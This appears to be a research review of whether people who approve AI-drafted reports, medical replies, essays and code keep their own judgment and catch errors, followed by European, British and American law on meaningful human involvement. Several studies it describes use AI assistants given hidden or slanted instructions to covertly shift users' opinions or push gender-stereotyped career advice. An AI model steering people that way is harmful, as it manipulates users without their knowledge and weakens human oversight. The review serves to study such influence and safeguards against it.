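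The team's analysts, most of them students, decide whether each alert from security software reflects a real intrusion or something harmless, then close it with a written report. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, two doctoral students joined the team and built an AI assistant, the Companion, that looks up the evidence on an alert and drafts the report. The draft contains a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) and a recommended action, which may be to do nothing. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six other analysts closed 108 alerts with its help.

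The analysts mostly took a draft nearly whole or discarded it. The median report had a similarity score of 96.7% when compared with its draft. Of the 108 reports, 59 scored at least 95% and 28 scored below 75%, on a scale where even a report written from scratch gets about 50%. The draft's decisions survived less often than its text:

| What the analyst kept | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least some of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
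| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |

The first row includes any report that reuses some of the draft's prose, but only 35 reports (32%) reproduced the text essentially verbatim. The similarity score can also overstate how much of the draft was kept. RapidFuzz, the software that computed it, returns 100% whenever every word of one text also appears in the other, so an analyst can delete whole sentences without lowering the score. The best evidence that analysts kept the AI's text but not its judgment comes from 20 reports that the researchers compared with their drafts by hand. In these, the analyst had pasted in the draft almost whole and changed only the recommendation.

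Analysts nearly always changed a verdict in the same direction. The study's counts imply this breakdown:

| Draft's verdict | Filed as benign | Filed as uncertain | Filed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts made 34 verdicts milder and only two more severe. They also removed the recommended action from 34 reports and never added a stronger one. The 38 benign drafts recommended no action, so there was nothing to remove from them. Analysts removed the recommendation from about half of the other 70 drafts, so the 69% in the first table overstates how often they followed the AI when it recommended action.

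These figures could mean that the analysts were exercising their own judgment. Of the 26 uncertain drafts they filed as benign, 15 were about the same kind of alert, for a Cloudflare tunnel, which makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. Hackers use such tunnels, but so do students with hobby projects. The analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary on their campus, and the Companion had no tool for finding this out.

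But in the same 26 reports, the analysts deleted the AI's stated uncertainty. That was right if they knew the answer. Tunnels being common on campus doesn't prove that a particular one is harmless, though, and later readers of the report will see a firm verdict with no sign of doubt. Closing an alert as benign is also probably the least work, so a tired analyst might make the same edit as a well-informed one.

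The 38 benign verdicts, all of which the analysts accepted, are just as ambiguous. If the AI mistook a real attack for harmless activity, the alert would be in this group.

Analysts reversed seven malicious verdicts and filed the alerts as benign. The researchers considered only one of these drafts a clear mistake. In five others, the verdict depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a known attack pattern. Analysts also rewrote more of the text in these seven cases. The median similarity between the draft and the final text was 67.9%, compared with 97.4% when the verdicts matched. How much of the text survived was therefore some guide to outright disagreement, but not to milder changes, since the median was still 96.4% when only one of the two verdicts, the draft's or the analyst's, was uncertain.

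The similarity is probably high partly because analysts influenced the drafts. Many rewrote the Companion's standing instructions. Median similarity was 98.2% for drafts produced under an analyst's own instructions and 69.8% under the original ones. The analysts who wrote instructions may have been the keenest users, but we would also expect this gap if the instructions helped the Companion anticipate what analysts wanted. Analysts could also shape decisions in conversation. One told the Companion to "change the report to block trycloudflare", and someone comparing the draft with the final report could credit that choice to the AI.

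The study has important limits. Analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion, and three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts. The researchers had built the tool they were evaluating. Nobody independently investigated the alerts again, so we don't know whether the analysts or the AI were right more often. We also can't tell from the records how the draft affected the analysts' decisions, because we don't know what they would have decided with a different draft.

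### Physicians who adopted the draft's content

An older study suggests that when physicians keep an AI's words, they also keep its judgment. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors in Boston answered simulated patient messages in 2023. They first wrote replies themselves, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until the drafts were acceptable to send. Two other physicians helped sort the contents of all the replies into ten categories, such as education or instructions to come in for an examination.

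The edited replies were similar in content to the AI drafts and clearly different from the replies doctors wrote themselves. The edited replies averaged 160 words, the drafts 169, and the doctors' own replies 34. Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors may have adopted the AI's assessment instead of using the AI to phrase their own.

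Some of this would happen even if the doctors' judgment stayed the same. A doctor who types 34 words leaves out a lot of advice they would endorse, and two doctors who edit the same long draft will naturally mention the same things. Extra advice about diet or rest needn't change any medical decision.

Omissions are more worrying because they are easy to miss, especially in a long and sensible reply. The AI drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in, and more likely to explain how to manage symptoms at home. If the edited replies did the same, some patients would have stayed at home when the same doctor, writing without a draft, would have asked to see them.

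### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

Researchers can measure how much of an AI's judgment its text carries by giving the AI a slant and randomly choosing who uses it. In the first large experiment of this kind, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. One group saw GPT-3 suggestions arguing that it was good, another saw suggestions arguing that it was bad, and a third wrote without AI. The suggestions appeared a sentence or two at a time, as in autocomplete, so the writers never had a full first draft.

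The slant moved the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the writers' answers in a survey afterward by about 0.2. In that survey, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without AI. Hurried writers were more affected, but the slant still moved the posts of people who spent four to six minutes on the task by 0.34 standard deviations. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of the AI's words, so counting only borrowed text would underestimate the AI's influence.

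Newer experiments found the same effect on people who used none of the AI's words. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first, suggestions favoring standardized testing shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Reading a list of the AI's arguments before writing had less effect than seeing them as suggestions.

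The second experiment measured people's opinions weeks in advance, on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. Those who wrote with a slanted assistant moved toward its position, while those who wrote without AI didn't change. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bad advice before and after, and that "nothing helped." The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the shifts may fade.

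A slant can also change a specific recommendation. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had 123 university students in Bangladesh read a short biography of an invented graduate and write a career plan for that graduate. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in the person's name and pronouns. Some students worked without AI, some used a model with neutral instructions, and others used a model with hidden instructions to steer men toward mostly male occupations and women toward mostly female ones.

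The table shows how often the recommended occupation matched the stereotype for the person's gender.

| | Essays by the AI alone | Essays by students |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 45% |
| Neutral AI | 35% | 39% |
| Biased AI | 74% | 71% |

The share of stereotyped recommendations was 71% with the biased assistant and 39% with the neutral one. This difference of 32 percentage points is close to what this report defines as the effect of a draft. The students wrote the final essays themselves, but in both AI groups their recommendations were about as stereotyped as those the model produced alone. The biased assistant mainly affected advice to women. Students who used it recommended a mostly female occupation to 70% of the women, compared with 15% in the neutral group. None of the 42 students in the biased group reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

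The exact figures are uncertain because each group had only about 40 students. The task also made it easy to follow the AI, because the students knew nothing about the graduate beyond the biography and nobody was going to act on their advice.

An AI may shift a writer's conclusions even if nobody has set it up to favor a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that took neither side of a question were 68.9% more common among people who relied heavily on AI than among people who had no access to it. But people without a strong opinion may rely on AI more, which could explain part of the difference.

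### Writers who react

Even when people feel free to reject an AI's text, it may influence them by interrupting their own thinking. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while they watched a replay of their session. Many had started by recalling their own experiences, but when a suggestion appeared, they stopped to judge whether they agreed with it. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

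Some participants accepted a suggestion just because it didn't contradict anything they planned to say. One planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but ended up with a critical post, because the AI's points about fake news and harassment "weren't wrong". Another disliked the AI's positive tone and argued against it, but in doing so wrote about subjects the AI had raised.

The participants generally felt in control because they could always change the text later. Their edits often shortened a sentence or made it sound more like them, but they tended to keep the underlying idea. An approver's sense of control is therefore poor evidence that the judgment was their own, and visible edits don't prove it either.

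Bhat and colleagues also analyzed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. After seeing a suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, a writer had about four times the odds of mentioning it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only words the writers typed themselves were counted. These figures may overstate the AI's influence, because the software continued whatever people had begun to write. Someone who had already brought up loneliness would therefore get more suggestions about it. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction and bullying, while those with the favorable one wrote more about staying connected.

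### When does judgment separate from text?

These studies differ partly in how easily a reviewer can see the drafter's judgment. A security analyst who disagrees with a draft can change the verdict and delete the last few lines. A doctor would have to notice a missing instruction, and a writer would have to notice which topics never came up. Similarly, in mergers, the drafter's advantage was clearer in a complicated clause than in the fees, which any client can see.

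A visible verdict isn't enough, though. Reviewers also need a reason to overrule it, such as knowing something the AI doesn't. The career plans plainly showed the recommended occupation, but the students had no information of their own to set against it, and they still followed the biased AI. The security analysts knew their campus, and in 12 of the 108 reports they filled in details about a device, a user or the traffic that the Companion's tools had failed to find.

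That advantage may not last. Analysts can add what they know to the AI's instructions, and one told the Companion that addresses ending in the university's own domain were not malicious. As the instructions cover more about the campus, analysts will need to correct the AI less often, so they will get less practice at disagreeing with it.

Forming a view before reading the draft should also help people keep their judgment separate from the AI's. In *Timing Matters* (2025), people who thought alone before using AI had ideas less similar to the AI's than those of people who used it from the start (0.65 compared with 0.90 on the study's similarity measure). But answering first only partly protects against the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then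 saw an AI's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched about 33% of the time.

Sticking to one's first answer can also be a mistake. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestions. With AI, they had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% without it. But the figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%, which suggests the doctors often passed over a correct answer from the AI.

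Whether people use the AI before or after forming their own judgment may matter less for accuracy than for independence. *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned physicians to use an AI from the outset or only after making their own assessment. According to the nephrology paper, physicians who started with the AI were 85% accurate and those who used it second were 82% accurate, compared with 75% for those who used only conventional resources.

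*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before the software shows them the AI's answer. It does not establish whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or just entrench a wrong first estimate. Either way, the office could use these records to count how often accountants changed their minds after seeing the AI's answer.

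## Do human approvers catch errors in AI drafts, and what helps?

Reviewers often miss more than half of the errors that researchers plant in AI drafts. People also make mistakes without AI, and in some medical studies they did better work with it, so these misses don't prove that AI drafting makes documents worse. Of the methods researchers have tried for making reviewers more careful, requiring written reasons has the best evidence of changing what people accept. The other methods mostly changed how people edited or how they felt about the result.

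### Planted errors in patient messages

In a 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edit them before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

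In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with a child's diagnosis. One physician corrected all four drafts. Afterward, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

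Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited the text but left the error in. An office that tracked edits would have counted their changes as evidence of human review.

The sample is small. If 13 out of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 41% to 85%. All the physicians worked in one hospital system. They may have read less carefully than usual because no real patient depended on their replies, or more carefully because researchers would review their work.

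A bigger problem is that no physicians answered the same messages without a draft. Physicians writing without one might also think of a stomach bug first. The study therefore shows that physicians are poor at catching these errors, but not that the drafts made their replies worse.

### Does AI help lower the total number of errors?

In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 11.0% of reports that other radiologists had written and in 12.3% of reports by AI.

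In a small experiment, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) compared reports written with and without an AI draft, a comparison that the patient-message study lacked. One radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting some from an AI draft and others from the standard template, which describes a normal chest. Half of the AI drafts contained one to three planted errors. Another radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per finished report when the report began as an AI draft, and 0.38 when it began from the template. That difference could be due to chance, but the median time per report was 435 seconds with an AI draft, down from 573 with the template.

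The template is also a first draft, and it is wrong for every patient with an abnormality. The experiment therefore compares two imperfect drafts, and a mostly correct AI draft may well be better than the template. The AI drafts were also easier to check than real AI drafts, because GPT-4 had built them from the scans' original reports and the screen highlighted every abnormal finding. Several of the researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI.

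Two larger sets of results also favor AI drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study in which AI-written preliminary reports on chest X-rays cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Radiologists also caught more of several kinds of abnormality. For example, they detected 90.8% of cases with a widened shadow in the middle of the chest, up from 84.3%. The study's corresponding author worked for the developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from AI drafts wrote reports that averaged 4.36 for quality, compared with 4.12 for colleagues who wrote their own. A senior radiologist revised all of these reports before anyone used them.

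But an average improvement can hide new mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

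| Radiologist's experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the images in front of them, so they could have caught every wrong suggestion without looking anything up. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did 37 percentage points worse when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right.

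*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports a similar problem in pathology, where an AI assistant improved performance overall but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable, behavior that trust alone can't easily explain.

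### Missing information in clinical notes

Human review seems to work much better on some drafts than on others. Many clinics use software that drafts medical records from speech. *For the record*, a review of this technology, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in these drafts from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often produce sentences that make no sense, which may be why people catch these errors more easily than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

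Omissions are harder to catch. The errors in the blood clot and ketoacidosis drafts were partly omissions, and the advice in those drafts could have been reasonable for a different patient.

Counting the errors that remain after review is also difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in five countries in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while a software reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, or the software may have been too strict. In another study the paper cites, the error rate reported by a software reviewer for the same 100 notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when researchers changed the definition of an error. An office that reports a low error rate after human review should therefore say who counted the errors and how.

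### An example with 1,000 drafts

Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies to patients, 5% of the drafts contain a serious fault, and approvers miss 70% of the faults. The number of faulty replies that go out is

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 35

The approvers catch the other 15 faults. If they judge the AI by the faults they notice, they will think it is wrong 1.5% of the time, when the true rate is 5%. The worse they are at catching faults, the more reliable the AI will seem to them.

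Whether 35 is a bad result depends on how often the same staff would make serious mistakes without AI. If they would make one in 5% of their own replies, AI drafting has reduced the number of faulty replies from 50 to 35. If they would make one in only 2%, it has increased the number from 20 to 35.

Now suppose that some of the faults are easier to spot than others:

| Type of fault | In the drafts | Share missed | Sent to patients |
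|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Subtle | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Total | 50 | 70% | 35 |

A better model then eliminates all the obvious faults but none of the subtle ones. Approvers read as carefully as before but now miss 90% of the faults instead of 70%. Faulty drafts fall by 40%, from 50 to 30, but faulty replies fall by only 23%, from 35 to 27. Anyone who tested only the drafts would overestimate how much the new model helps patients.

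Approvers may also relax when they see fewer mistakes. Even if they missed all 30 faults, 30 faulty replies would go out, which is still fewer than 35. But if the new model eliminated only 10 of the obvious faults and approvers then stopped catching anything, 40 would go out, which is more than 35.

This can happen only while more than 3.5% of the new model's drafts are faulty, because below that rate even approvers who caught nothing would send out fewer faulty replies than before. This assumes that the remaining faults are no more harmful than the old ones, which may be wrong if the obvious faults were mostly spelling mistakes.

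### Are people less careful when faults are rare?

Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is plausible, but every physician saw the same number of faulty drafts, so the study can't test it.

A little more evidence comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check despite a "silent" defect in the other two. The programmers knew that the check covered only basic functionality.

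The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). After 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programmers who were advanced in Python fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. People spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8).

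Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. If this is right, a failure makes people more careful, but a single good result is enough to undo that effect.

Eleven tasks by six people are too few to establish this, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, programmers did about equally well on silent defects before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

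Other evidence is indirect. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals, respondents said they verified an average of 70% of what AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the AI more checked less, and those who had seen it make errors checked more. The survey doesn't show whether respondents skipped passages because they seldom contain errors or because they had grown complacent.

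The radiology review also describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI saved radiologists time only on X-rays where it had found nothing. Reading time for those fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds, while X-rays with findings took as long as before. That is a sensible way to save time if the AI rarely overlooks anything, but when it does, the radiologist gives that X-ray less attention than before.

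In most of these experiments, faults were far more common than an office would tolerate in an everyday tool. Four of the 18 patient messages had errors, as did 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. If people become less careful when faults are rare, they could miss a larger share of them in everyday work. Testing this would require randomly varying how often the drafts are wrong, which none of these studies did.

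Software that checks drafts has trouble with rare errors too. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had language models proofread 1,000 radiology reports. The simplest method flagged 192 reports for human review, but only 12 to 14 real errors were found per 1,000 reports, so more than nine in ten warnings were false alarms. Checking in three passes cut the number of flagged reports to 88 and found about as many real errors. Most of the warnings were still false, though, and human reviewers may learn to ignore them.

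### Do better drafts make people miss more?

*How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, the May 2026 study of video descriptions for blind viewers, suggests that beginners change better drafts less and finish them sooner. Thirty beginners edited some drafts from a model given professional guidelines and others from a model told only to describe the scene. They kept 93% of the drafts written with guidelines and 67% of the others, by an index that counts timing as well as wording. Editing took about 14 minutes with the better drafts, compared with 31 with the worse ones.

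One cooking video showed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both drafts left it out. The table shows how many people included the instruction in their final descriptions.

| Starting point | Included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| No draft | 14 of 16 |
| Better draft | 5 of 8 |
| Worse draft | 1 of 6 |

People noticed the instruction most often when they had no draft, which suggests that a draft can distract from what it leaves out. But people with the better draft did better than those with the worse one, possibly because they had less to clean up. In an average session, people deleted 11 passages from the worse draft and only one from the better draft. Giving people bad drafts to keep them alert could therefore easily fail. However, the groups were small, and the researchers picked this example after the fact.

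Editors rarely corrected subtle errors in the better drafts. A draft for an origami video had the paper turned 45 degrees instead of 90, and only 1 of 13 editors corrected it. Another draft misplaced a circle on a diagram of a neuron, and 2 of 15 editors changed the description. Nobody described these two videos without a draft, so we don't know how many people would have made the same mistakes on their own.

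Editing can also add errors. One person changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

### Requiring written reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether asking people to explain their decisions makes them think about AI suggestions. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes. The researchers had designed four of these to be bad, such as one that cited invented references and one that drew an illogical conclusion. All 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason each time.

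| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

The difference for sound suggestions could be chance, so students who had to give reasons became more selective rather than more suspicious of all suggestions. This is the clearest evidence here that a remedy can improve decisions.

Students still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were shallow. Some accepted a bad suggestion with a comment like "worth adding". Others wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, so they may have rejected some of them without finding the flaw.

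Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time rose from about two minutes to five. In the example with 1,000 drafts, the same proportional benefit would reduce faulty replies from 35 to about 22. At three extra minutes per draft, this would take 50 hours of staff time, or nearly four hours for each faulty reply prevented. That might be worthwhile if the errors are as serious as a missed blood clot, but not if they are misspelled names.

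The benefit could be smaller for approvers of AI drafts. The students could reject a suggested change and keep what they had written, but an approver who rejects a passage in an AI draft may have to write a replacement.

Which choice reviewers have to justify probably matters too. The students had to justify both accepting and rejecting a suggestion, whereas staff at two federal agencies reportedly had to justify only their disagreements with the AI.

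### Questioning the AI's plan

Some AI tools show a draft along with a plan that lists the steps they propose to follow. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people judge the draft. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth answered none.

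People who looked for assumptions were the least likely to accept a faulty draft, and those who answered the what-if questions were the most likely. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. Participants still found the what-if questions more helpful, so asking staff which safeguard they like may not show which one works.

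The paper also reports a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In this model, looking for assumptions cut the odds of a correct judgment by about half compared with no questions. In the model, people also did better on the tasks with errors, although the unadjusted figures show they did worse. Both results would make sense if the model was accidentally set up to predict wrong judgments instead of right ones, in which case looking for assumptions helped. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such questions improve decisions.

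### Comments instead of rewritten text

An AI can also comment on specific passages and leave the rewriting to the person. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 people revised essays with two versions of an AI assistant. One attached short comments to the relevant passages, and the other answered in a chat window, often with rewritten text.

When the task was to fix grammar and style, people pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 22.5% of the essay with the chat and 6.8% with the comments. When they had to improve the essay's structure, they still pasted less from the comments, but they changed about the same share of the essay with both. One participant said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

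People felt more in control with the comments and found the work more demanding. The comments also changed how people edited, but Lou and colleagues didn't measure whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes. Feeling in control doesn't show that they did, since people who wrote with slanted assistants also felt in control.

### Deciding first, rival drafts and feedback

The studies of faces and medical diagnoses suggested that people rely somewhat less on an AI's answer if they form their own view before seeing it. Tao and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which people used AI advice more critically if it arrived after a delay or only when they asked for it. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the designs that worked best in those experiments were often the ones people found frustrating. The experiments tested advice on decisions, so the benefit may not carry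 over to long drafts. The baking powder example gives some reason to think it might, since nearly everyone who worked without a draft included the instruction.

An office could also show approvers two drafts with different recommendations. Approvers could then no longer treat one draft as the default, and would have to look for a reason to prefer one. But they would also have twice as much to read, and both drafts might leave out the same thing. None of the experiments above tested this. The what-if questions come closest, because they ask people to imagine an alternative, and they didn't clearly help.

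Telling people what they missed may be more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects the programmers fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. The programmers' confidence hardly changed, so they may have become better at finding defects but not at recognizing when they had missed one. An office can give this kind of feedback only if it knows which drafts were faulty, which is one reason to plant errors.

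## When does human approval count as oversight?

European and British law give people extra rights when a machine alone makes an important decision about them. An organization avoids some of the resulting duties if a person really took part in the decision, so courts and regulators have had to decide what counts as taking part.

### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with a few exceptions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether that right still applies when another company receives the machine's output and makes the final decision.

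SCHUFA is a German firm that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, "OQ" in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The ruling was also meant to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank generally couldn't because it lacked the information.

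By the same reasoning, an AI-drafted refusal could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. But the evidence in the case doesn't quite match the court's test, which is whether the bank draws strongly on the score. The share of low scores that end in refusal doesn't show whether the scores caused the refusals. A bank that looked only at applicants' income and debts might have refused mostly the same people.

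Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse its output. These rules don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were still waiting for the technical standards they need to comply.

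Article 14 is mainly about what the overseer is able to do, so an override button that nobody presses might satisfy much of it. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, provided they don't profile people or materially influence the outcome. Companies that sell drafting software may be tempted to claim this exemption because a person always signs, but a signature doesn't show whether the draft materially influenced the outcome.

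Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with new rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organizations may usually still make such decisions, but they must tell the people affected, let them respond to the decision and contest it, and give them access to a human. The limits are tighter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

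The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, explains what "meaningful" human involvement might require in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's limitations. They must consider the relevant data and step in before the decision takes effect. They must do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some with no human involvement. Organizations should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

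According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that employers often described their recruitment software as supporting human decisions when humans often had no meaningful involvement.

These rules cover only some AI drafts. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that an AI summary of a meeting usually falls outside them, but software that ranks hospital patients by urgency falls within them if no human meaningfully reviews the ranking. A drafted reply to a patient could fall within or outside the rules, depending on whether it affects the patient's treatment.

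The ICO's own example shows how hard the test is to apply. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement, but a manager who had issued all of the last 300 warnings the system suggested could also say they reviewed the data first.

### Judges who sign one side's draft

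American judges often ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the court's findings, so appeals courts have long had to decide whether a judgment copied from such a draft is the judge's own.

The leading American case is *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). Phyllis Anderson sued a North Carolina city that had hired a man instead of her to run its recreation program. The trial judge announced that she had won, gave brief reasons, asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings and let the city object to them. The Supreme Court criticized the practice of copying such drafts, but held that even findings adopted word for word are the court's own, and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. Here, the judge had decided the case before Anderson's lawyer wrote the draft, and then changed the draft considerably.

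In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), a case about a baby who suffered brain damage at birth, the trial judge copied 321 of the 368 paragraphs of the reasons almost word for word from the family's written arguments. An appeal court ordered a new trial. Canada's Supreme Court disagreed, because copying alone doesn't prove that a judge failed to think independently. The judge had rejected some of the family's important arguments, which suggested independent consideration of the case. The Supreme Court then examined the findings on their merits and upheld the liability of only one of the doctors.

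Both courts therefore treated how much of the draft's wording survived as weak evidence about whether the judge had exercised judgment. They looked instead at how the judge had reached the decision and whether the judge had changed anything important in the draft.

Courts do not always accept a judge's signature on a draft written by one side. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), a federal appeals court sent back a case because the judge had signed one side's draft of an entire opinion and nothing in the record showed independent thought. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), a death penalty case from Georgia, the state had drafted the judge's order without the defense knowing, and the order discussed testimony from a witness who had never testified. The US Supreme Court said it had never decided whether the usual rule covers findings that a judge obtains secretly from one side, or findings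 that contain signs that the judge may not have read them.

A person's approval of an AI draft should not get the same benefit of the doubt as a judge's signature. Judges get it partly because they hear the evidence and the opposing arguments before they sign, and because the losing side can appeal. Someone who approves AI drafts has often heard nobody argue against the draft, and may know the case only from the screen that shows the draft.

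### Is a responsible person enough?

The simplest argument for human approval is that somebody has to answer for the result. Utah, which is testing AI that prescribes medicine, puts a licensed physician's name on every prescription. This ensures "an accountable practitioner behind every order", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A patient then knows whom to complain about, and a physician who could lose their license has a reason to read carefully.

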